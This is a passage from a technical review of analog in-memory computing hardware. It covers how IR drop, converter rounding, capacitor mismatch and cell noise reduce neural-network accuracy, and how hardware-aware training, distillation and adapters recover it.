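| Rows | Largest conductance | Wire resistance per cell | Loss at the far end |
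|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 µS | 0.35 Ω | 2% |
| 256 | 25 µS | 0.35 Ω | 3% |
| 512 | 25 µS | 0.35 Ω | 10% |
| 512 | 25 µS | 0.70 Ω | 19% |
| 64 | 650 µS | 0.35 Ω | 4% |
| 128 | 650 µS | 0.35 Ω | 16% |

Doubling the conductance or the wire resistance roughly doubles the loss. Doubling the number of rows nearly quadruples it, because the wire gets longer and also carries more current.

The average cell loses two thirds as much as the farthest one, and the column's digital scale can correct that average loss. In the third row of the table, the remaining error is about 3% of the output. This is close to Karfakis and Gupta's 4%, and to the 2.3% that Luquin and colleagues calculate for IR drop alone. Karfakis and Gupta compare their error with the step of a 4-bit ADC, which is about half the typical output in their setup. Luquin and colleagues compare theirs with the other circuit errors, which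 are smaller still, and find it about equal to PCM read noise. When they raised the wire resistance up to tenfold, accuracy fell towards chance unless they corrected for the drop.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. Karfakis and Gupta probably used the time-averaged version of IR drop, since Rasch and colleagues built that version into IBM's simulator. If it underestimates the error fivefold in Karfakis and Gupta's networks, the 4% becomes 20%. That would exceed the typical rounding error of their 4-bit ADC, about 14% of the output (half the output size divided by √12). Luquin and colleagues' 2.3% comes from random inputs, which probably cause less error than a real layer's inputs. In their simulations, even modest IR drop markedly reduced the accuracy of ALBERT, a compact language model. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same network with the same array.

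IR drop is clearly large in other designs. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) compares ReRAM with ferroelectric tunnel junctions, which store a value as electric polarization. Increasing the array from 64 to 1,024 rows cut the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 decibels for both, so the error grew at least tenfold relative to the signal. The ferroelectric cells still worked well with 256 rows, but the ReRAM cells needed arrays of 64 rows, and smaller arrays use more energy.

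Wire resistance alone is a poor guide to how much IR drop matters. In *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a simulated classifier identified 28 of 30 images correctly at 0.001 ohms per segment but only 18 at 0.1 ohms, with the sensing resistance scaled to match. Yet Rasch and colleagues found IR drop minor at 0.35 ohms, more than three times that resistance. The effect was small because their cells had a low conductance of 5 µS. They had to multiply the IR drop by 11.7 to raise the total error of a matrix-vector product from 15% to 20%.

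### Clipping and rounding in the converters

An ADC has a fixed number of output codes, which it spreads over a fixed range. Rasch and colleagues set the range from −10 to 10, so an 8-bit ADC has 254 steps of 0.08 and a 4-bit ADC has 14 steps of 1.4. Their output noise of 0.04 is about half an 8-bit step. Ten full inputs on maximal weights give an output of 10, which saturates the converter, so an eleventh does not increase the reading.

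A random column rarely reaches the limit. In the standard test, the typical output is about 3.2, and roughly one output in 500 exceeds 10. Large outputs are more common after training, which makes columns respond strongly to particular patterns. If all 512 inputs have full size and their signs match the signs of the weights 55% of the time instead of 50%, the expected output is 10. Clipping and rounding depend on the column's total, which depends on all its inputs and weights.

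The table shows how different ADCs would read four outputs of the same array.

| True output | 8 bits, range ±10 | 4 bits, range ±10 | 4 bits, range ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 9.0 | 8.98 | 8.57 | 2 |

With 4 bits, a range that fits the large output erases the smallest one, while a range that suits the small outputs clips the large one to less than a quarter of its value. With 8 bits, the wide range works for all four. Giving each column its own range would reduce the problem, but according to Karfakis and Gupta, the extra reference circuits would take up about as much area as the ADC. Many designs therefore use one range for the whole array, so a few columns with large outputs set the resolution for the rest.

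The same choice arises for inputs at the DACs. Karfakis and Gupta found an extreme case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In its second layer, the first token of every prompt produces an input of 17,616, while inputs from all other tokens stay below about 9. An 8-bit DAC covering the whole range would have steps of 139 and would round every other input to zero. Their calibration method clips extreme values, but the first token still made the DAC's range 3.83 times wider.

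Faster reading can also make rounding coarser. Luquin and colleagues tested a scheme that splits each input into two short pulses, one for its upper four bits and one for its lower three, which cuts the reading time from 127 to 22 nanoseconds. During the upper pulse, each tick adds eight to the count. Any charge left over when a pulse ends goes uncounted, so on average the upper pulse loses four counts instead of half a count. The error at the ADC output was 2.62 times as large as with a single long pulse.

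### When the ADC's response curves

An ADC's steps may also be uneven. Rasch and colleagues model an S-shaped response that flattens gradually as the output approaches the limit. With their central setting, the curve is 2.25z / (1 + |z|/4), where z is the true output. It turns 1 into 1.8, leaves 5 unchanged and turns 10 into 6.4. Each column's ADC has a slightly different curve, so equal sums in two columns can give different readings. The error depends only on the column's total and on which ADC reads it, but a scale and an offset cannot straighten the curve.

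Good circuits are nearly linear. After calibration, the ADC that Luquin and colleagues simulated was highly linear in its input current. It was less linear at low currents, where the voltage-regulating circuit stopped working properly, but adding a small bias current largely fixed this. *A 65nm 8b-Activation 8b-Weight SRAM-Based Charge-Domain Computing-in-Memory Macro* (2022) reports an 8-bit ADC whose measured output stayed within 1.2 steps of a straight line.

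### Capacitor mismatch

Chips that add charges avoid the nonlinear response of memory cells and most of the IR drop, but their accuracy depends on the ratios between capacitors. If the capacitors only add up the rows, a capacitor that is 1% too large acts like a weight that is 1% too large, and the array stays linear. Many designs also use capacitors to combine the bits of an input, where a mismatch causes an error that varies with the input's value.

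Suppose eight capacitors with sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 represent the bits of an 8-bit input. The value 127 uses the seven smaller capacitors, which add up to 127 units, and 128 uses only the largest. If the largest is 1% too small, 128 produces 126.7 units, so the output falls when the input rises from 127 to 128.

Such a large error is unlikely in this binary-weighted design, because the largest capacitor consists of 128 small ones whose random errors mostly cancel. If each small capacitor is off by 1%, the large one is off by only about 0.09%. But the design takes up a lot of area. The C-2C ladder saves space by using capacitors of just two sizes, but this means that little averaging occurs in its most significant bit, where a 1% error shifts the output by more than a full step.

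*Effect of Capacitor Mismatch Nonlinearity on Inference Accuracy in Analog Compute-in-Memory Architectures* (Alorf, Taylor and Chen, 2025) compares these two designs with a third, the split design, which joins two smaller binary-weighted arrays through a unit capacitor. The choice of design hardly affected accuracy on handwritten digits, but on harder tasks the C-2C ladder reached only 9.74% accuracy, against 99.06% for the split design and 99.29% for the binary-weighted one.

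Mismatch also makes whole columns differ in gain. In measurements on *CAP-RAM* (2021), a 65-nanometre SRAM chip, the gain varied from one slice of the array to the next because the capacitors that sample the inputs, share the charge and set the ADC's step all varied in size. A digital scale factor for each column can correct these differences. The chip's designers suggest a single correction curve for the curvature that all the slices have in common.

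## How much accuracy is lost, and which errors cost most?

A network put on an analog array unchanged can lose most of its accuracy within a day. Karfakis and Gupta simulated 512 × 512 ReRAM arrays with 6-bit ADCs, one day after the weights were written. The image transformer ViT-B/16 correctly classified 37.4% of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, compared with 84.5% in floating point. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Retraining or rearranging the weights recovers much of the lost accuracy, as the next two sections describe.

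The main cause of accuracy loss depends on the ADC's resolution. On PCM arrays of the same age, ViT-B/16 reached 4.0% accuracy with 4-bit ADCs, 44.1% with 6-bit ADCs and 44.4% with 8-bit ADCs. Going from 4 to 6 bits gained 40 points, but going from 6 to 8 gained only 0.3, so errors in the cells probably cause most of the remaining 40-point loss.

Accuracy also falls steeply as the cells get noisier. On ReRAM with 8-bit ADCs, the unmodified ViT-B/16 scored 24.8% five days after writing. When Karfakis and Gupta halved the programming, read and drift noise, it came close to its floating-point accuracy without any adaptation. When they doubled the noise, only the most complete versions of their adaptation method recovered most of the loss. The typical weight error five days after writing is about 3.5% of the largest weight, so this network starts to fail as the error rises from roughly 1.7% to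 3.5%.

An older estimate allows slightly more error. Wang and colleagues simulated a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and found the accuracy loss unacceptable once the spread of each cell exceeded 4% of its range. Each weight uses two cells with independent errors, so the limit is about 5.7% per weight. Classifying images into ten categories tolerates more error than classifying them into a thousand.

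### Eleven networks on one simulated chip

In the broadest comparison of unmodified networks, from 2023, Rasch and colleagues simulated eleven networks on 512 × 512 PCM arrays with 8-bit converters, using the equation and the cell model described earlier. They did not change the weights and tuned only the digital settings, such as input ranges and output scales, over 1,000 batches.

Raw error rates are hard to compare across tasks, because guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time on ImageNet and far less often on a yes-or-no question. Rasch and colleagues therefore use normalized accuracy:

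A = 1 − (e_chip − e_float) / (e_chance − e_float)

Here e_chip is the error rate on the simulated chip, e_float the error rate in floating point and e_chance the error rate of random guessing. A is 100% if the chip matches floating point and 0% if it does no better than guessing. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, has an error rate of 30.50% in floating point and 37.98% one hour after its weights are written to the chip. It loses 7.48 of the 69.4 points between floating point and guessing, so its normalized accuracy A is 89.2%.

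| Network and task | Kind | Floating-point error | Error after an hour | Normalized accuracy after an hour | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 5.80% | 13.14% | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | convolutional | 20.00% | 25.11% | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | convolutional | 30.50% | 37.98% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | convolutional | 23.87% | 36.51% | 83.4% | 70.6% |
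| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | convolutional | 25.57% | 35.59% | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | convolutional | 21.53% | 34.14% | 83.9% | 68.1% |
| BERT, paraphrase detection | transformer | 14.60% | 22.87% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
| ALBERT, paraphrase detection | transformer | 15.08% | 32.00% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| LSTM with Markov model, speech | recurrent | 14.05% | 15.43% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| LSTM, next-word prediction | recurrent | 72.90% | 73.11% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
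| RNN-T, speech | recurrent | 11.80% | 12.33% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward, lost almost no accuracy. In the first hour, the convolutional networks lost between 6% and 17% of their normalized accuracy, BERT lost 16% and ALBERT lost a third. On ImageNet, the more accurate networks lost most of their lead. The four networks' error rates ranged from 21.5% to 30.5% in floating point, but after an hour all four were between 34% and 38%.

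ALBERT did worse than its score of 66.8% suggests. Its task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and about two thirds of the pairs do, so always answering "yes" is wrong only about 32% of the time. ALBERT's error was 32.00% in every simulated run, as it would be if the network gave the same answer every time. The published score implies that guessing is wrong about 66% of the time. Measured against always answering "yes" instead, ALBERT kept none of its advantage and BERT kept about half.

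The speech networks became more accurate over time. RNN-T's error fell from 18.90% one second after the weights were written to 12.33% an hour later. Rasch and colleagues explain that drift had shrunk the weights, so the outputs fitted the ADC's fixed range better.

How the weights are mapped onto the cells matters as much as the kind of network. In a February 2023 preprint, Rasch and colleagues clipped every weight beyond 2.5 standard deviations before writing it. ResNet-18's error after an hour was 47.91%, ten percentage points higher than in the published version. RNN-T's normalized accuracy was 81.4% in the preprint and 99.4% in the published version, while BERT's was 97.3% and 83.9%, which reverses their order. For unmodified networks, the gap between recurrent networks and transformers therefore depends partly on the mapping.

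The published figures for the ResNets seem reproducible. Karfakis and Gupta rebuilt the same setting and measured accuracies after one day of 61.3% for ResNet-50 and 56.1% for ResNet-18, compared with 62.2% and 59.9% from Rasch and colleagues. With a ReRAM model in place of PCM, the accuracies fell to 58.1% and 44.9%.

### Raising one error at a time

Rasch and colleagues tested which errors do the most harm by increasing one error at a time in retrained versions of these networks. They raised each error, such as output noise, until the total error of a random matrix-vector product grew from its standard 15% to 20%, and measured how much normalized accuracy each network lost one hour after its weights were written.

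Errors that act on the inputs or outputs reduced accuracy the most. These were coarser DACs and ADCs, output noise, and an ADC with an S-shaped response. Errors that act mostly on the weights, such as programming error, read noise, IR drop and stuck cells, reduced accuracy much less. Convolutional networks were the most sensitive and recurrent networks the least.

This ranking measures harm per unit of matrix-product error, which differs from the harm each error does on a real chip because the test compares a very poor converter with slightly worse cells. Raising the matrix-product error from 15% to 20% takes an additional independent error of about 13% of the output, because √(0.20² − 0.15²) = 0.13. The typical output in this test is 3.2, so the added error is about 0.42. Output noise, normally 0.04, has to grow about tenfold to add that much. Rounding adds that much when the ADC drops from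 8 bits to about 4. Weight errors together need to grow by only a third, because they already make up nearly all of the original 15%.

Rasch and colleagues also ran a test that is more useful to a designer, increasing each error until a network lost 1% of its normalized accuracy. ResNet-18 reached that point at only 1.2 times the standard level of total PCM noise, while the next-word LSTM tolerated 3.3 times that level. All the networks could use 6-bit DACs instead of 8-bit ones with little loss, and fast read noise could be up to three times larger. By this measure, ResNet-18 has very little margin for noise in its cells, even though weight errors come low in the ranking.

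### Why equal average errors cost different amounts

The output error caused by inaccurate weights shrinks with the inputs, but output noise does not, so noise distorts weak signals most. Suppose the inputs to a layer become four times smaller, so that the typical output falls from 3.2 to 0.8. The error from the weights is still 13% of the output, but output noise of 0.42, which was also 13% of the output, is now 53%. A network has many such weak signals, and a test with random inputs of fixed size does not include them.

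Severe IR drop or an ADC with an S-shaped response concentrates error in the largest outputs. A column gives a large output when its input matches the pattern in its weights, so later layers depend heavily on these values. The average error over all outputs doesn't show this because large outputs are rare.

Errors that persist reduce accuracy slightly more than errors that change. In the stress test, programming errors reduced accuracy a little more than fast read noise did.

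The shape of the weight distribution affects the size of the errors. Rasch and colleagues drew random weights from distributions ranging from compact to long-tailed, and mapped the largest weight to the largest conductance. The matrix-product error rose quickly once the tails became as long as those of the Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a bell curve. If one outlier is twice as large as the next-largest weight, every other conductance in the array is half what it could have been. The outputs shrink too, but the output noise and the ADC steps stay the same size, so they cause a larger relative error. This helps explain why a different mapping could change ResNet-18's error by ten points.

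### Stuck cells and sensitive layers

The damage from a stuck cell depends on the value it is stuck at. The least robust of the eleven networks tolerated 0.42% of cells stuck at zero before losing 1% of its normalized accuracy, and some recurrent networks tolerated 3 to 4%. When cells were stuck at the maximum or at a random value, 0.05% was enough to cause a noticeable drop in some large convolutional networks. In a full 512 × 512 array with one active cell per weight, 0.42% is about 1,100 cells and 0.05% is about 130.

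Cells stuck at the maximum reduce accuracy more than cells stuck at zero because most trained weights are small. If the maximum weight is 1, a weight of 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 when its cell sticks at zero and by 0.9 when it sticks at the maximum. Designs that spread each weight over several pairs of cells should tolerate more faults.

Some layers are far more sensitive to noise than others. Rasch and colleagues gave one layer at a time 15 times the usual PCM noise, with minimal noise elsewhere, and ranked the layers by the accuracy lost. They then removed the PCM noise from the most sensitive layers, one by one, until normalized accuracy reached 99%. These layers held 2% of the parameters in ResNet-50 and 6.4% in ResNet-18. Only about half of the columns in these layers needed protection from the noise.

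These networks had been retrained and were already at 98.7% and 98.4%, so protecting the layers closed a gap of less than one point. It is unclear whether protecting so few layers would be enough for an unmodified network that has lost much more accuracy. The result also varies between networks. DenseNet-121 needed 11.3% of its parameters protected in the published version, but more than 60% in the preprint. WideResNet-50 never reached 99%, because converter and output errors alone lowered its accuracy by about 2%.

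### Does the ranking hold up?

Rasch and colleagues ranked IR drop among the milder errors and found that it could grow about tenfold before it caused trouble. Because their model averages the current over each pulse, they estimated the real margin at perhaps threefold. IR drop appeared more serious in later work by Luquin and colleagues, whose model follows the current at each instant. They tested BERT and ALBERT on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Training both networks with random weight noise had made them resilient to ADC rounding and PCM read noise, but it protected them much less well against IR drop.

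Like the S-shaped ADC, IR drop probably causes errors that depend on the input in a way that random noise does not reproduce. How much it matters depends on the design. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulation of unmodified ViT-B/16 with 6-bit ADCs on PCM, accuracy was 44.1% without IR drop and 45.2% with it at twice the normal wire resistance.

For converters, the 2026 results support the ranking only at low precision. The 4-bit ADCs that ruined ViT-B/16 are about as coarse as the ones the stress test implies. With 8-bit converters, weight errors cost more. Karfakis and Gupta also simulated two small language models, first with programming error alone and then with 8-bit converters added:

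| Model | Floating point | Programming error only | With 8-bit converters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.3% | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.4% | 40.7% | 39.3% |

Phi-3-mini lost about twice as many points to programming error as to the converters, and Llama-3.2-1B lost about six times as many. The stress test may also have understated the effect of weight errors, because Rasch and colleagues had retrained their networks with weight noise, at a strength tuned for each network. This retraining should make networks more tolerant of weight errors than ordinary training does.

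### Kinds and sizes of network

*NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that vision transformers tolerate less noise than convolutional networks of similar size on a simulated chip that computes attention digitally. Rasch and colleagues' 2023 stress test had found convolutional networks the most fragile, but the only transformers it tested were text models. The two studies also prepared their networks differently. Rasch and colleagues retrained theirs, while *NeuroSim V1.5* used networks that were quantized after training and not retrained.

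The design of a convolutional network also affects how much accuracy it loses. Wang and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a wide residual network, which adds the input of a block to its output and uses batch normalization to rescale its layers. In simulations with small arrays and 8-bit ADCs, the plain network kept acceptable accuracy without training for those limits, but the residual one did poorly. They suspect that batch normalization is part of the cause, because ADC errors shift the distribution of values it relies on.

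Larger language models seem to lose less accuracy. If guessing scores 25%, the accuracies in the last column of the table above normalize to 88% for Phi-3-mini and 59% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. With 4-bit ADCs on PCM, one day after writing, Phi-4 scored 58.1% on the four benchmarks, while four smaller models with 1 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 23.9% and 25.7%. On ReRAM, Phi-4 scored only 31.5% despite its size. The convolutional networks show no such advantage for larger models. WideResNet-50 has almost three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but lost about the same share of its accuracy.

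Multiple-choice tests may understate the loss for a model that has to write its answer. Most language models generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) computed the linear layers of two language models on a cluster of 16 flash chips and everything else digitally. The noise level was equivalent to random errors of about 15% in each weight. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which generates text token by token, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

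LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, starts from a masked answer and fills in its most confident tokens first. Its accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. Redrawing the weight errors at every round gave no consistent benefit, which rules out simple averaging as the reason for the small drop. The round in which a token is finalized seems to matter more. When Feng and colleagues forced a small diffusion model to finalize a token in round 8 instead of round 0, the mismatch in the text that followed dropped from 0.835 to 0.265.

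## Can training make a network tolerate the errors?

Training can recover most of the accuracy lost to random weight errors, without any change to the chip. Hardware-aware training simulates the chip's errors in software while the network learns, so the network finds weights that still work when the errors are present. The method works less well when the errors depend strongly on the input or when the simulated errors differ from the real ones. For the largest models, it also takes a lot of computing.

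### The training loop

Ordinary training runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works backward to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Many later methods are variations on the one by Joshi and colleagues, who changed this loop as follows.

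1. Start from a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.
2. For each batch, draw a random error for every weight and add it to a copy of the weights. The standard deviation of the errors is η × W_max, where W_max is the largest weight in the layer.
3. Run the batch through the noisy copy and compute the loss.
4. Work backward through the clean weights, update them and discard the noisy copy.
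5. Clip every weight that lies more than 2 (or, for a larger network, 2.5) standard deviations from zero.
6. Recalculate W_max, so that η stays constant, and take the next batch.

η comes from a single measurement of the hardware. The PCM cells had a typical error of 0.94 µS on a range of 25 µS, so η was 3.8%. At that noise level, accuracy fell by at least one percentage point if training started from random weights, skipped the clipping or used an unsuitable learning-rate schedule.

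In the earlier two-weight example, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25 and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1. If the random errors are +0.05 and −0.02, the noisy copy gives 0.2 × 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.083 instead of 0.075. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1, the update subtracts 0.008 × 0.2 from the first clean weight and 0.008 × 0.1 from the second, leaving 0.4984 and −0.2508. The next batch starts from those values with new random errors.

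Joshi and colleagues simulated only weight errors during training. Rasch and colleagues also simulated output noise and the limited ranges of the converters, and let training adjust the digital scales. The input scale α is especially important. If it is too small, the DAC clips large inputs, and in one test this raised the error of a matrix-vector product from the usual 15% to more than 35%. If it is too large, the signals become too weak relative to the output noise.

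A tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient of the converters' rounding step is zero almost everywhere and gives the weights no useful signal. Training usually handles this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats the step as if it did nothing in the backward pass. This is the simplest kind of surrogate gradient, a usable gradient used in place of the true one.

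### Why it helps

If every weight has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

average loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) × Σᵢ ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

where L(w) is the loss with clean weights. The sum is the curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 200, and another has a loss of 0.15 and a curvature of 2. Ordinary training favours the first. With σ = 0.038, their average losses are about 0.24 and 0.15, so training with noise favours the second. In a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, the curvature is the same for every set of weights, so noise makes no difference. In a deep network the curvature varies, and training can reduce it.

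Outlying weights also make noise more harmful, because the errors scale with the largest weight. When a column's input matches its weights, the ratio of the output to the noise is |w| / (η W_max), where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With η = 3.8%, this ratio is about 26 for a column dominated by one large weight and about 600 for a column of 512 weights of equal size. Rasch and colleagues found that the stored conductances were much more compact after retraining than the original weights. This was partly due to the gradients and the clipping, and partly due to giving each column its own digital scale, which requires no retraining.

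The weights may move less than this explanation suggests. Joshi and colleagues found that retraining mainly changed the batch normalization parameters, while the weights stayed close to their original values. This explains why an ImageNet network recovered in only 8 passes through the training data. However, Rasch and colleagues' results suggest that recalibration alone often isn't enough. Most of their "unmodified" networks still lost several points, even though the digital settings had adjusted to the chip. The next section covers methods that leave the weights alone but do more than recalibrate.

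### From one network to eleven

Joshi and colleagues first tested ResNet-32, a small image classifier with a floating-point accuracy of 93.87% on CIFAR-10. After noise training and a simulated transfer to PCM, it scored 93.7%. A version trained with 4-bit rounding, roughly the effective precision of the cells, lost more than a percentage point of accuracy in the same transfer. Rounding gives the same error every time, so training with it does not prepare a network for random errors. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 reached 71.6% with noise training, about 6 points higher than with either ordinary or 4-bit training.

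They then wrote all 361,722 weights of ResNet-32 to a real PCM chip, using two cells per weight. Accuracy was 93.75% about 25 seconds after writing. Without drift correction, it fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. Correcting for drift with one scale factor per layer kept it above 92.6% for a day. The chip read the cells one at a time and software did the arithmetic, so the experiment tested the cells but not a complete analog computation.

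Rasch and colleagues extended the method to the eleven networks described in the previous section. The table gives their results on the same simulated PCM chip, from their February 2023 preprint.

| Network | Floating-point error | Error after an hour | Error after a year | Normalized accuracy after an hour | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 5.80% | 7.08% | 8.36% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
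| WideResNet-16 | 20.00% | 20.03% | 21.31% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.50% | 32.21% | 35.31% | 97.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.87% | 24.82% | 27.16% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.57% | 28.22% | 36.09% | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| WideResNet-50 | 21.53% | 23.82% | 27.87% | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| BERT, eight language tasks | 17.47% | 17.55% | 17.99% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| ALBERT, eight language tasks | 19.46% | 20.45% | 22.18% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
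| LSTM with Markov model | 14.05% | 14.29% | 14.52% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| LSTM, next-word prediction | 72.90% | 72.94% | 73.04% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| RNN-T | 11.80% | 12.36% | 13.28% | 99.4% | 98.3% |

Five of the eleven networks lost less than 1% of their normalized accuracy in the first hour, and two of the recurrent networks were still within that limit after a year. The large image classifiers did worst. DenseNet-121 was 10.5 points worse than floating point after a year, because the variation in drift keeps growing and because Rasch and colleagues chose each network's training noise to give the best average over one second, one hour, one day and one year, rather than for one year alone.

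The largest gap from floating point after an hour shrank from 21.81 points to 2.65, both for DenseNet-121. Retraining explains only part of this, because in the published version a better mapping of the original weights cut the gap to 10.02 points without retraining. If the retrained result is about the same in both versions, the better mapping accounts for roughly 12 of the 19 points of improvement.

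### Language models

Retraining a large language model is harder, because the original training data is usually unavailable and a full training run is very expensive. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) worked around both problems by having the trained model generate text, then training a copy on that text while simulating hardware errors. The copy learned to match the original model's probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. They applied the method to Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B.

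Their setup had 8-bit DACs and ADCs. The noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 2 to 3% of the largest weight in its column. More noise made the models more robust but less accurate. Each layer's input range was learned during training and then fixed. It started at 15 to 18 times the typical size of the inputs, because clipping early in training stopped the models from converging, and tightened as training went on to reduce rounding error. All the ADCs shared one fixed range, which reduced average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

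Accuracy improved as the training text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, then levelled off. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of the text used to train the original models, but 200 times as much as was used in the digital method that Büchel and colleagues built on. Ordinary web text worked nearly as well as generated text, as long as the copy was trained by distillation.

With realistic hardware noise, both models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. This is a lower standard than the one Rasch and colleagues used, because 4-bit models are somewhat less accurate than floating-point ones. The 4-bit models were poorly suited to analog hardware because, as Joshi and colleagues also found, training for rounding did not make a network robust to noise. Büchel and colleagues also argue that calibrating a chip cannot replace training, because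 it leaves random errors uncorrected.

Training on twenty billion tokens is practical for a model with a few billion parameters but much less so for one a hundred times larger. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) calls retraining infeasible for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many groups of weights for each token. Even for much smaller transformers, training that simulates the hardware can run out of graphics-processor memory, according to *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024).

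That paper's solution is to leave the analog weights unchanged and train a small digital correction beside them, called a low-rank adapter. The adapter multiplies the input by two thin matrices and adds the result to the array's output. For a 512 × 512 array, an adapter of rank 8 has 8,192 weights, about 3% of the 262,144 in the array. A chip can also switch tasks by loading another adapter, which avoids rewriting the cells, a slow process that uses a lot of energy. The drawback is extra digital arithmetic at every step. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) likewise adapts large language models without retraining all of their weights.

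### Training the attention pattern as well as the answer

Most hardware-aware training adjusts a network based only on its final output. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) found in *ABNAT* that, in image transformers, noise also disturbed the attention maps, which determine how much each part of an image influences the others. Even when digital circuits compute the attention, its queries and keys come from noisy analog layers. In a 12-block transformer, the disturbance was small in the first eight blocks and rose sharply in the last four. Across noise settings, the average disturbance had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy.

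ABNAT runs each image through a frozen clean copy of the network and through a noisy copy that is still learning. The loss for the noisy copy has three parts:

L = L_task + 3 × L_output + 50 × L_attention

L_task compares the noisy copy's answer with the correct label, L_output compares its output probabilities with those of the clean copy, and L_attention compares the two copies' attention maps. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Each network in the lower three rows was trained and tested at the same noise level.

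| Training | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86.28% | 64.34% | 10.06% | 2.09% |
| Noise, correct labels only | 84.98% | 79.23% | 71.52% | 58.86% |
| Noise, labels and clean outputs | 87.20% | 82.69% | 74.99% | 62.45% |
| ABNAT | 87.62% | 83.95% | 78.66% | 70.14% |

ABNAT beats plain noise training by 11.28 points at the highest noise level and 2.64 points at the lowest. Matching the clean copy's outputs accounts for 3.59 of the 11.28 points, and the attention term for the rest. These noise levels are not comparable with the 3.8% in Joshi and colleagues' work, because ABNAT's simulation stores one bit per cell and makes each cell's error proportional to its conductance. At a noise level of 0.20, a weight with all eight bits set is wrong by about 12%.

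The method adds no work when the chip runs, but training takes 83% longer than plain noise training and uses 54% more memory at its peak. Aligning only the last four blocks cuts the extra time to 41% and lowers average accuracy by 0.41 points.

Attention alignment clearly helps small image transformers, but the evidence that it makes language models usable on noisy hardware is weak. At a noise level of 0.20, adding it lowered the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B, a language model, from 2,330 to 941. A perplexity of 941 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were picking each word from 941 equally likely options, so it is still useless.

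### Errors that training cannot absorb

In *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, Fang and Wang (2026) asked which errors a network can learn to tolerate. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a simulated chip that had 8-bit ADCs, weight variation, read noise, IR drop and a tenth of its cells stuck. Without hardware-aware training, accuracy was 35.77%. They then varied one error at a time and kept the others at their standard values.

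| Error | Simulated output, where Wx is the correct one | Could training compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Read noise | (W + E)x, where E is random and averages zero | Yes |
| Weight variation and drift | Wx with each weight multiplied by its own factor | Yes |
| Stuck cells | Wx with some weights replaced by constants | Yes, at moderate fault rates |
| Simple IR drop | Wx with the inputs scaled down according to the overall load | Yes |
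| Detailed IR drop | Wx + Δ(W, x), where Δ depends jointly on weights and inputs | No |
| ADC rounding | Wx rounded to the nearest step | No, without a surrogate gradient |

Whether training succeeded depended less on the size of an error than on its effect on the gradients. Large random errors left the gradients stable, and training succeeded. Detailed IR drop made the gradients vary widely from batch to batch, and training collapsed. Rounding made the gradients vanish. Results with stuck cells were between these extremes, because a stuck weight cannot learn but the other weights can compensate if there are enough of them. Fang and Wang suggest storing each weight as the average of several cells. By their formula, using four cells halves the random error that faults cause.

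These results come from one small network and one training procedure, and Fang and Wang do not claim that the same limits apply elsewhere. The rounding failure is the less worrying of the two because straight-through gradients are already standard. With 8-bit ADCs, simulating the rounding made little difference, with accuracy at 89.28% with it and 89.36% without it. On the harder CIFAR-100, training with straight-through gradients remained stable at 4 bits but collapsed at 2 bits.

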